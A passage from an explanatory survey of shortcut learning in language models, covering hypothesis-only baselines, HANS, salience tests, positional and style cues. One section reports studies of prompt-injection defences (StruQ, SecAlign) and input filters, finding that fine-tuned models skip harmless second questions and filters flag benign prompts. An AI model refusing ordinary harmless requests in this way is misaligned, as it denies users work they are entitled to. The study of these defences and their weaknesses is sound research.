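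Neither number measures how many examples a cue affects. The combination of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" has an odds ratio of 10.01 but occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The five single words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradictions in SNLI are also rare, each occurring in at most 3.2% of contradictions. A classifier that exploits the wording of hypotheses therefore has to combine many rare cues.

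### Labelling without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured the combined effect of these cues with a partial-input baseline. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on examples from the same sources as the training data and 52.3% on examples from other sources, compared with about 35% for the most common label. The small difference between the two MNLI scores suggests that the cues come more from the writing task than from the subject matter.

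In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
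| MNLI (development set) | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules that altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gain, as a proportion of the score for the most common label, was largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In SNLI, 88% of hypotheses with "sleeping" and all 52 with "Nobody" were contradictions. In MPE, people labelled the hypotheses after they were written. The most frequent word associated with contradiction there was "sitting", and only 51% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions.

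A model can sometimes score well without the premise for reasons other than an artifact. SPR contains statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because the regularity holds in the world as well as in the dataset. In another dataset, FN+, the likely cue was bad grammar. Its creators had made many non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in an unsuitable word, which often made the sentence ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

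### Easy and hard examples

These baselines show that a model could do well without using the premise. To find out whether ordinary NLI models also rely on cues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it had not. They then tested three leading models of the time, all trained on both the premise and the hypothesis.

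| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MNLI figures are for the test set that shares its sources with the training data. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. The gap of 20 to 30 points is consistent with that conclusion, but hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring less common inferences. The models must also have used something besides the baseline's cues, because a model that used exactly those cues would get every hard example wrong, and these models got 56% to 73% of them right.

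Training only on hard examples would not solve the problem either. If developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" will all be neutral or entailed, and the word will become a cue for those labels. Removing easy examples would also remove some from which a model could learn legitimate facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

### Cues that a partial input cannot show

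A dataset can contain cues even if a hypothesis-only baseline scores at chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair of words determined the label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
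|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model given both can label every example correctly without using the meaning of either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a natural pattern of this kind in SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% when it saw only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The extra word therefore solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone could not. Given the word "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. The most similar training examples included descriptions of children smiling at cameras. That association is partly knowledge of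 the world, but the word "camera" alone does not establish that anyone is smiling.

### Word overlap and HANS

Word overlap is another cue, and a model needs both sentences to use it. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis made up only of premise words is an entailment roughly 96% of the time. This is consistent with workers often writing entailments by deleting words from the premise.

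McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three rules that a model could learn from such data. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence heuristic applies only to hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent heuristic also requires that stretch to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. They counted how often each rule gives the right answer in MNLI's training data.

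| Heuristic | A pair for which it fails | MNLI pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 |

The first rule is therefore right for 89% of the pairs it covers, and the other two are right for about 95%. The counterexamples may also do less to stop a model from learning the first rule than expected from their number. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat negation as a second cue and still use the first rule.

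To test whether models learn these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs, with 1,000 generated from each of 30 templates. The rules give the right answer for half the templates and the wrong one for the other half. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being implausible. Where a template depended on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

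BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, it did as follows.

| Heuristic | BERT on cue-agreeing pairs | BERT on cue-conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

A rule based only on word overlap would score 100% on pairs where the first sentence entails the second and 0% on pairs where it doesn't. BERT came close to this pattern, with some exceptions. When the second sentence was a clause that followed "if" or "unless" in the first, and so need not be true, BERT correctly rejected entailment in about half of cases. It never did so when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

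McCoy and colleagues think BERT failed because MNLI provided too little training signal for using word order, and they doubt that the model was unable to represent it. In earlier tests, the same pre-trained model had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data also raised its scores.

People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Unlike the models, crowd workers who passed an attention check did about equally well on both labels, scoring 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. Three linguists averaged 97%.

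The zero for swapped subjects and objects came from one trained copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The same architecture and data can therefore produce models that depend on word overlap to very different degrees, and in-distribution scores are almost no help in telling these models apart.

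### Do the models still read the premise?

HANS tests models on unusual sentences, whereas Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, started from ordinary test examples. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

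For example, one hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". It contradicted the original premise, in which she was walking an ox in a green field. The new premise, in which she rides the ox across the Sahara, entails the hypothesis, but any cues in the hypothesis still pointed to "contradiction".

They edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label, and tested a RoBERTa model that had trained on both sentences.

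| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The other 300 examples came from a related task where a model judges whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The researchers rewrote the hypothesis and kept the new sentence. RoBERTa scored 75% and 76% for the two directions of change.

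The model's accuracy averaged 73% on SNLI, but it was right in only 21 of 50 cases where the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger say that accuracy was consistently above 70% and do not explain this exception. It may occur because neutral hypotheses contain added details, such as a purpose, and a model has to find all of them in the new premise before it can answer "entailment".

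A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero, so RoBERTa's 42% shows that it was using the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set, and the drop after the edits suggests that cues in the hypothesis still influenced it, though some of the drop may be because the new premises are harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude only that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might ignore context, not proof that it does.

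### Planted words with a known answer

Researchers can also look for cues with salience methods, which score each word in an input to estimate its effect on the model's output. These methods often disagree. In one film review, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while two others gave it the lowest.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested such methods on models with known shortcuts. They added 20% more examples to each of three datasets, two of film reviews and one of online comments. The extra examples were copies of real texts with made-up words inserted, and these words determined the label. In the simplest version, one word meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the others, a word counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two words determined the label.

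They confirmed that the models used the planted words. Models trained on the data with planted words scored at least 99.7% on new texts in which only those words predicted the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Planting the words lowered average accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 points.

For BERT, the best method was the L2 norm of the gradient, which measures how sharply the output changes with small changes to the numbers that represent a word. Between 87% and 100% of the words it ranked highest were planted, compared with 29% to 59% for another common method, which multiplies the gradient by the word's representation. For LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, the multiplication method found every shortcut that consisted of one word, while the L2 norm found only about half of the planted words when a shortcut involved two.

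A highlighted "not" is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone has tested the highlighting method on the same type of model. Even then, the evidence is limited, because the planted words used in the tests were perfect predictors and natural cues seldom are.

### Finding cues and editing them out

A more direct test is to change the cue in an input while keeping the correct label. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), an early example, appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis to add a negation, or "and true is true" to reduce the share of its words that also appear in the premise. Both phrases make the sentences odd, and experimenters can only test this way for cues they already suspect.

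UNMASK, the system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates both the search and the edits. For MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the system had repaired faulty code and removed duplicates.
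2. The system counts how often each pattern occurs with each label, and keeps those with a significant association and an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in two separate parts of the data. It then selects the ten best by strength, precision and frequency.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it predicts, and checks whether the trained model wrongly gives that label more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
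4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the result. The system counts a pattern as used if the model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

In the last step, BERT was found to use nine patterns and RoBERTa six, and these results were the same in three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

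| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Fall in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
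| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | Neither |

The overlap patterns had the largest effects, although their odds ratios were modest. Common cues may affect a model more than rare but reliable ones. But part of the difference may come from the editing, because removing an overlap pattern means rewording much of a sentence, while removing a negation may change only a few words.

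The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that they don't use it. The average fall of 7.4 points was similar to the falls for patterns that passed. The test had only 27 usable examples and, by the researchers' estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The fourth pattern in the table is better evidence that a cue can be in the data without a model using it. On the same 78 examples, removing it had a clear effect on BERT (p = 0.0025) and almost none on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

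Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts because words such as "terrible" express the sentiment itself. None of the 13 patterns they could test qualified as a shortcut, and the average effects were below 1 point. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewritten review expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT could evidently classify it from those. The small effects therefore do not show that BERT ignores words such as "terrible".

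Their results for online comments show that the method cannot by itself distinguish words a model should ignore, such as "Muslim", from words it may rely on, such as "idiot". In a test on toxic comment detection, the system found that BERT relied on names of religious and ethnic groups. Removing these names, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, cut the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid".

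## Positional cues: where the answer or instruction sits

A positional cue is where something appears in the input. For example, the answer may always be in the first sentence of a passage. Positional cues are easier to isolate than lexical cues such as the word "not", because an experimenter can usually move a sentence within a passage without changing the answer to a question.

### Answers in the first sentence

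Extractive question-answering models output the positions of the answer's first and last words. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested what these models learn when those positions are skewed in the training data. They trained three models on the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training examples whose answer is in the first sentence. The models were BiDAF (an older network), BERT, and XLNet (which encodes the distances between words). As a control, they trained the same models on an equal number of randomly drawn examples. They tested all of them on SQuAD's ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, up to 100.

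| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answer always in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same examples, cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same examples, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

BERT scored 37.48 overall. It scored 85.81 when the test answer was in the first sentence, about the same as the control model's overall score, and 12.12 when the answer was anywhere else.

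Questions answered in the first sentence might differ from others in some way besides position, for instance by asking for definitions more often. The shuffled version rules this out as the main cause, because BERT gained 44 points when only the order of the sentences changed. This is the kind of comparison that the causal claim (premise 4) requires. The remaining gap of about 3 points to the random sample leaves little for other explanations to account for.

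Cutting each passage to its first sentence worked nearly as well, even though the answer was still always in that sentence. This is probably because the training passages then had no later sentences, so the model could not learn to rule them out.

Ko and colleagues also compared each word's initial representation in BERT with its representation in the last layer. In the model trained on first-sentence answers, the two were unusually similar for the first few words of a passage and less similar after that, which suggests that the model kept less information about later words.

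Later sentences can also act as the cue. BERT scored 43.14 when every training answer was in the second sentence, 52.89 for the third, 58.01 for the fourth and 66.69 for the fifth or later. The damage shrinks as the answer moves later, even though most of these training sets are smaller. This is probably because sentences vary in length, so the fourth starts at a less predictable point than the first.

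The shortcut largely persisted when BERT received randomly spaced position numbers with the words still in order, which raised the score from 37.48 to only 50.49. Supplying the answer-position pattern during training, so that the model gains less by learning it, raised the score to 81.64. On answers outside the first sentence, this correction raised the score from 12.12 to 79.79. The result depended on letting the model learn how strongly to apply the correction to each example, since a simpler version reached only 42.24.

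The positional cue was perfect in these experiments but is much weaker in the full SQuAD training set, where a third of the answers are in the first sentence. BERT trained on the full set scored almost the same on first-sentence answers (88.68) as on the others (88.61). Ko and colleagues therefore show the effect of an extreme skew, but give no evidence that ordinary SQuAD models fail because of sentence position. They also expected models that generate their answers as text to suffer less than models that select a span of the passage, but did not test this.

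### Distance from a shared word

A follow-up by Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, combined position with word overlap. It measured the relative position d of an answer, which is the distance to the nearest word that occurs in both the question and the passage. For an answer that runs from word s to word e, a shared word at place j is at distance

- j − s if it comes before the answer
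- 0 if it is inside the answer
- j − e if it comes after the answer

and d is whichever of these distances has the smallest absolute value. If the passage says "This changed in 1924" and the question asks "in what year", the shared word "in" comes directly before the answer, so d = −1. A model could exploit a dataset full of such cases by looking just to the right of shared words.

Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on subsets of SQuAD selected by d and tested it at each distance. In some runs, they added the same type of correction as Ko and colleagues. The table gives the F1 scores.

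| Training examples | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.82 | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 | 90.14 |
| Only d ≤ −1 | 88.34 | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 |
| Only d ≤ −1, corrected | 86.72 | 86.25 | 74.26 | 82.66 | 82.81 |
| Only d ≥ 1 | 74.63 | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 | 89.44 |
| Only d ≥ 1, corrected | 80.41 | 79.97 | 71.33 | 87.53 | 84.33 |

Among the distances in the table, the model trained on d ≤ −1 lost about 2 points at those within its training range and 13 to 21 points at those outside it. The correction recovered between a third and a half of the lost points at d = 0 and d = 1, but lowered performance by about 2 points at d ≤ −1.

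This experiment had no control trained on a random sample of equal size. The small losses at distances seen in training suggest that having less data explains little of the failure. But questions whose answers follow a shared word may differ in other ways from those whose answers precede one, and it wasn't possible to test this by shuffling the words.

### Two small models with exact control

In a synthetic task, experimenters can decide exactly what position predicts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) by writing out every step. In one version, the networks had to determine whether a sum is even, and the final answer appeared at either an odd or an even position in the written working. The researchers trained the networks only on examples where the parity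 of this position agreed with the correct answer and tested them only on examples where it disagreed, generating the numbers the same way in both.

The network was right on 100% of new examples of the training type and 9.7% of the reversed ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network was following the cue. A second network trained on the same expressions received only the current sub-calculation at each step, which hid the place of the answer in the whole working. It scored 99.7% on the reversed examples, so they were no harder in themselves, and access to the cue caused the first network's failure.

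A similar-looking failure has a different explanation. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network to read a sum as text and give its remainder after division by 97. In training, the sum always came at the start of the input. The network was 99.0% accurate on new sums in that position, but accuracy fell to 0.7%, about chance, when eight characters of filler came first.

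Position cannot be a cue here, because where a sum appears doesn't affect its result. The network had never processed digits at those positions. Training on sums that started anywhere from character 10 to character 70 raised accuracy to at least 97% at the tested positions in that range. However, the retrained network scored 5.7% at the start of the input, where the original had scored 99.0%. The extra training widened the range of familiar positions without teaching the network to ignore position.

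If reversing a suspected cue pushes a model's accuracy well below chance, the model relies on the cue. A fall to chance is weaker evidence, because unfamiliar input can also cause it.

### Harmless questions in second place

Positional shortcuts can also arise when developers fine-tune a large model for safety. Applications often combine a developer's instructions with outside material, such as a web page, and the model should not obey instructions in that material. StruQ and SecAlign are two fine-tuning methods meant to teach this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the methods' side effects on harmless text by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asking the model to answer both. The table shows how often models did not answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

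| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues counted as a refusal any response from which they could not extract an answer, including blank and badly formatted ones. Whether or not these were true refusals, Llama-3 with StruQ answered 60% of first questions correctly and 5% of second ones.

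The 90% figure for Llama-3 overstates the effect of position. The Llama-3 prompt put the second question in a separate field labelled "input", and StruQ trains models to treat such a field as data, not instructions, so ignoring a question there is partly the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompts kept both questions together in the user's message, so the 62.2% and 89.6% figures are better evidence of a positional shortcut. The figures for the undefended models are a weaker baseline than they look, because the paper's appendix describes them as coming from questions asked one at a time.

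A further test used prompts with five harmless questions each. The share of questions that Mistral with StruQ answered fell sharply from the second question on, while undefended Mistral answered at a steady rate. The undefended model could handle such prompts, so the failure must have come from fine-tuning rather than prompt length. Li and colleagues attribute it to training data in which the text the model should reject tends to come late in the prompt. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require retraining the models with positions balanced, as Ko and colleagues did by shuffling sentences.

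Li and colleagues also tested a lexical cue by checking whether words common in attack data make a defence reject harmless text. As a control, they replaced the suspect word with a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. They report that the suspect words raised rejections and the control terms did not, but they give no figures for the control.

Li and colleagues report how often separate filters, which screen prompts before a model sees them, flagged 113 harmless prompts before and after such words were removed. ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them, so it clearly relied on them. The share LakeraGuard flagged fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%. LakeraGuard had flagged 9.1% of a different set of harmless prompts, and they attribute the 49-point gap between the two sets to the words. But most of the gap remained after the words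 were removed, so it must come largely from other differences between the sets. The effect was inconsistent among the fine-tuned models. Mistral with SecAlign, for example, rejected none of the prompts containing the words.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found a related shortcut in models fine-tuned to distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's text. The models used closeness to the start of the input to identify the developer's instructions. Changing only the position numbers attached to the words reproduced the effect.

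### Preferences that training data need not explain

A model can also favour certain positions without having learned that they predict the answer. The best-known candidate is the "lost in the middle" effect, which Liu and colleagues described in 2023. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), they gave language models a question and many documents, and varied the position of the one relevant document. Models such as GPT-3.5 answered best when that document was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle, giving a U-shaped graph of accuracy against position.

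Part of this may follow from the design of transformers, which most current language models use. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention updates every word's representation with a weighted average of representations from across the text. Most language models use a causal mask, which limits this average to the word itself and earlier words. The first word can therefore contribute to every later word, and in the next layer it contributes again through all of them.

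Before training, the weights in the average are roughly equal. Chowdhury models a layer of such a network as

N = (1 − α)I + αM

Here M replaces each word's representation with the average of its own and those of all earlier words. The I term leaves each representation unchanged and stands for the residual connection, which carries it past the attention step. For a three-word text, the formula gives the following shares of influence on the last word's final representation.

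| Layers | Averaging only (α = 1): first, second, third word | With a residual connection (α = 0.5): first, second, third word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

Averaging alone gives the first word a growing share of the influence as layers are added. The residual connection preserves more of the last word's influence, so with two or three layers the middle word has the least.

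Chowdhury measured the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer copy of Qwen2, an open language model, using inputs of 2,048 words or word pieces. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Removing the model's positional encoding, which marks each word's position, made almost no difference. The pretrained version had the same overall shape. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports a compatible result. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, calculations that included a residual connection adapted to each model matched measured influence much better than calculations without one.

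These studies measure how strongly a small change to each word affects the output, not how often a model finds an answer in a given place. Chowdhury does not claim that training cannot overcome the initial pattern.

Experiments on trained networks show a larger role for training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the networks still did better on early positions, and this advantage grew with more layers. The preference cannot be a learned cue, because position did not predict the label. But the U-shape appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions, not when it favoured the first, middle or last position alone.

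Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, found a similar split in causes when they trained language models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from its beginning, although every item mattered equally. Models that had to recall only the last few items were better at those nearest the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced a U-shaped recall curve. A larger Llama model recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end.

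The preference for the beginning seems to depend on reading from left to right. Salvatore and colleagues found it in an older type of network that also reads left to right, but not in T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shape in Falcon Mamba 7B, which reads from left to right but does not use attention, so other mechanisms can also produce a U-shape.

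### Telling the two apart

A positional shortcut and a built-in preference can cause the same mistakes on a given test, but changes in training affect them differently.

| Observation | Learned positional shortcut | Preference from the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| The network before any training | Absent | Already present |
| Training answers spread evenly over positions | Disappears | Can remain |
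| Training answers moved to another place | Moves with them | Still pulls towards the same place |
| The same model before and after fine-tuning | Appears with fine-tuning | Present in both |

The results of Ko and colleagues fit the first pattern, because the preference moved to whichever sentence held the training answers and shuffling removed most of the damage. The parity cue fits it even more clearly, since no known property of transformers favours even positions over odd ones. The unanswered second questions are probably a shortcut too, because they became common only after fine-tuning. However, nobody has tested this by rebalancing the fine-tuning data.

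These cases match the account of failure through non-robust features. The arithmetic network and the preference for early items in networks trained on evenly spread data do not, because position did not predict the label in training (premise 1). Both kinds of network can still make errors on new data, but removing cues from the training set would not prevent them. The arithmetic network needed examples at more positions, and correcting a built-in preference may require changing the architecture.

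The "lost in the middle" effect in large models may come partly from training data and partly from architecture. Wu and colleagues suggest that people often put important information at the beginning and end of a text. If so, a model could learn during pre-training that these positions matter, and this feature would be non-robust wherever documents are structured differently. The architecture would favor the same positions. Separating the two causes would require pre-training a large model again on text with the important information elsewhere.

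The architecture can also determine which positional cues a network learns. Wu and colleagues trained networks with a causal mask on data that favoured both ends of the list. The networks learned both preferences when they had a positional encoding, but only the preference for the first position when they did not. A network can thus learn only one of two equally strong cues in its training data, much as BERT and RoBERTa learned different lexical cues from the same NLI data.

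Option order in multiple-choice questions raises the same problem of diagnosis. Suppose a model chooses option A in 40% of four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Shuffling the options would show whether the choice follows their content or their position, and relabelling them in the same order would show whether the letter itself is the cue. To find where the preference came from, an experimenter could fine-tune copies of the model on answer keys skewed towards A, skewed towards D and evenly spread. A preference that follows the skew and disappears with the even key is a shortcut that fine-tuning can create and remove. One that survives the even key comes from the architecture or from pre-training, but this test cannot distinguish between them.

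## Style cues: length, formatting and sentence form

Style is form that can be separated from content, such as length, formatting, sentence pattern or register (how formal a text is). In practice the two are often hard to separate. Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain. One answer gives the method in 20 words, and another adds 30 words to warn that the method damages wool. The second answer is longer because it is more complete, and cutting it to 20 words would remove the warning. If the extra 30 words only expressed sympathy about the stain, the second answer would be just as long but no more useful than the first.

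Style cues are harder to test than positional ones because changing a text's style means rewriting it, which may change its meaning.

### Planting a style in classifiers

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with three kinds of planted cue. Occurrence cues are particular words, such as "honestly". Concept cues are topics, such as a beer's aroma in a review of its palate. For style cues, the researchers had Llama2-70b rewrite texts in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

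In the Yelp reviews used for training, the chance that a review was formal rose with its rating, from 0% for one star to 100% for five, in steps of 25 percentage points. The rest were casual. One test set had the same pattern and another reversed it, so every one-star review was formal. The researchers did the same with a set of short texts with four emotion labels.

If all five ratings are equally common, a classifier that uses only register is most accurate when it gives formal reviews five stars and casual ones one star. Its accuracy would be 40% on the usual pattern and zero on the reversed one. BERT's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 41.5% when the pattern was reversed, so it relied on register but also used the content.

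The next table gives macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, for the usual pattern and then the reversed one.

| Planted style | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register, Yelp | 61.2 → 39.7 | 64.8 → 61.8 | 51.7 → 41.7 | 64.6 → 39.5 |
| Author, Yelp | 60.5 → 27.1 | 62.6 → 57.2 | 55.6 → 42.2 | 51.5 → 43.2 |
| Register, emotions | 80.5 → 31.3 | 70.7 → 34.8 | 75.4 → 39.8 | 73.5 → 42.1 |
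| Author, emotions | 64.2 → 19.2 | 57.3 → 25.9 | 49.6 → 15.7 | 56.9 → 20.2 |

Every model's score fell. The larger Llama2 model lost more than the smaller one in three of the four rows and about as much in the fourth, which covers register in the emotion texts. On those texts, reversing the register lowered BERT's score by 49 points, about as much as reversing a link with the word "honestly" (48 points). So a cue spread over a whole text can lower a score as much as a single planted word can.

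Style may also be harder to filter out than a cue confined to one sentence, because selecting sentences cannot remove a style they all share. A2R, a method that first selects the sentences relevant to the label, scored almost as well as before when Zhou and colleagues put a cue in one added sentence. When they reversed the register of the Yelp reviews, its score fell from 51.1 to 19.1, a larger loss than BERT's.

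When the researchers weakened the planted link between register and rating, the losses shrank in most cases, as expected if the link caused them. But the rewriting may also explain part of the losses. The researchers acknowledge that it could have changed the correct label of some middling reviews. In the reversed Yelp test, the formal texts also include all the angriest reviews, which may sound milder after a formal rewrite. Training a model on rewritten reviews with no link between register and rating would show how much the rewriting contributed to the losses.

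### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* tested a more abstract style cue, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, and called a frequent sequence a syntactic template. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact its own template. For example, sentences linking a place to its country all had the same template as "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]".

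The models then had to complete facts in sentences that followed either the template from training or the template for another kind of fact. The researchers also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words with the same parts of speech, or paraphrased the sentence, which changed the template too. The table shows the percentage of correct completions, first with the fact's own template and then with another.

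| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the original wording, switching to another template lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points. Substituting antonyms had little effect as long as the template stayed the same, which suggests that the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. The researchers conclude that syntax can override meaning.

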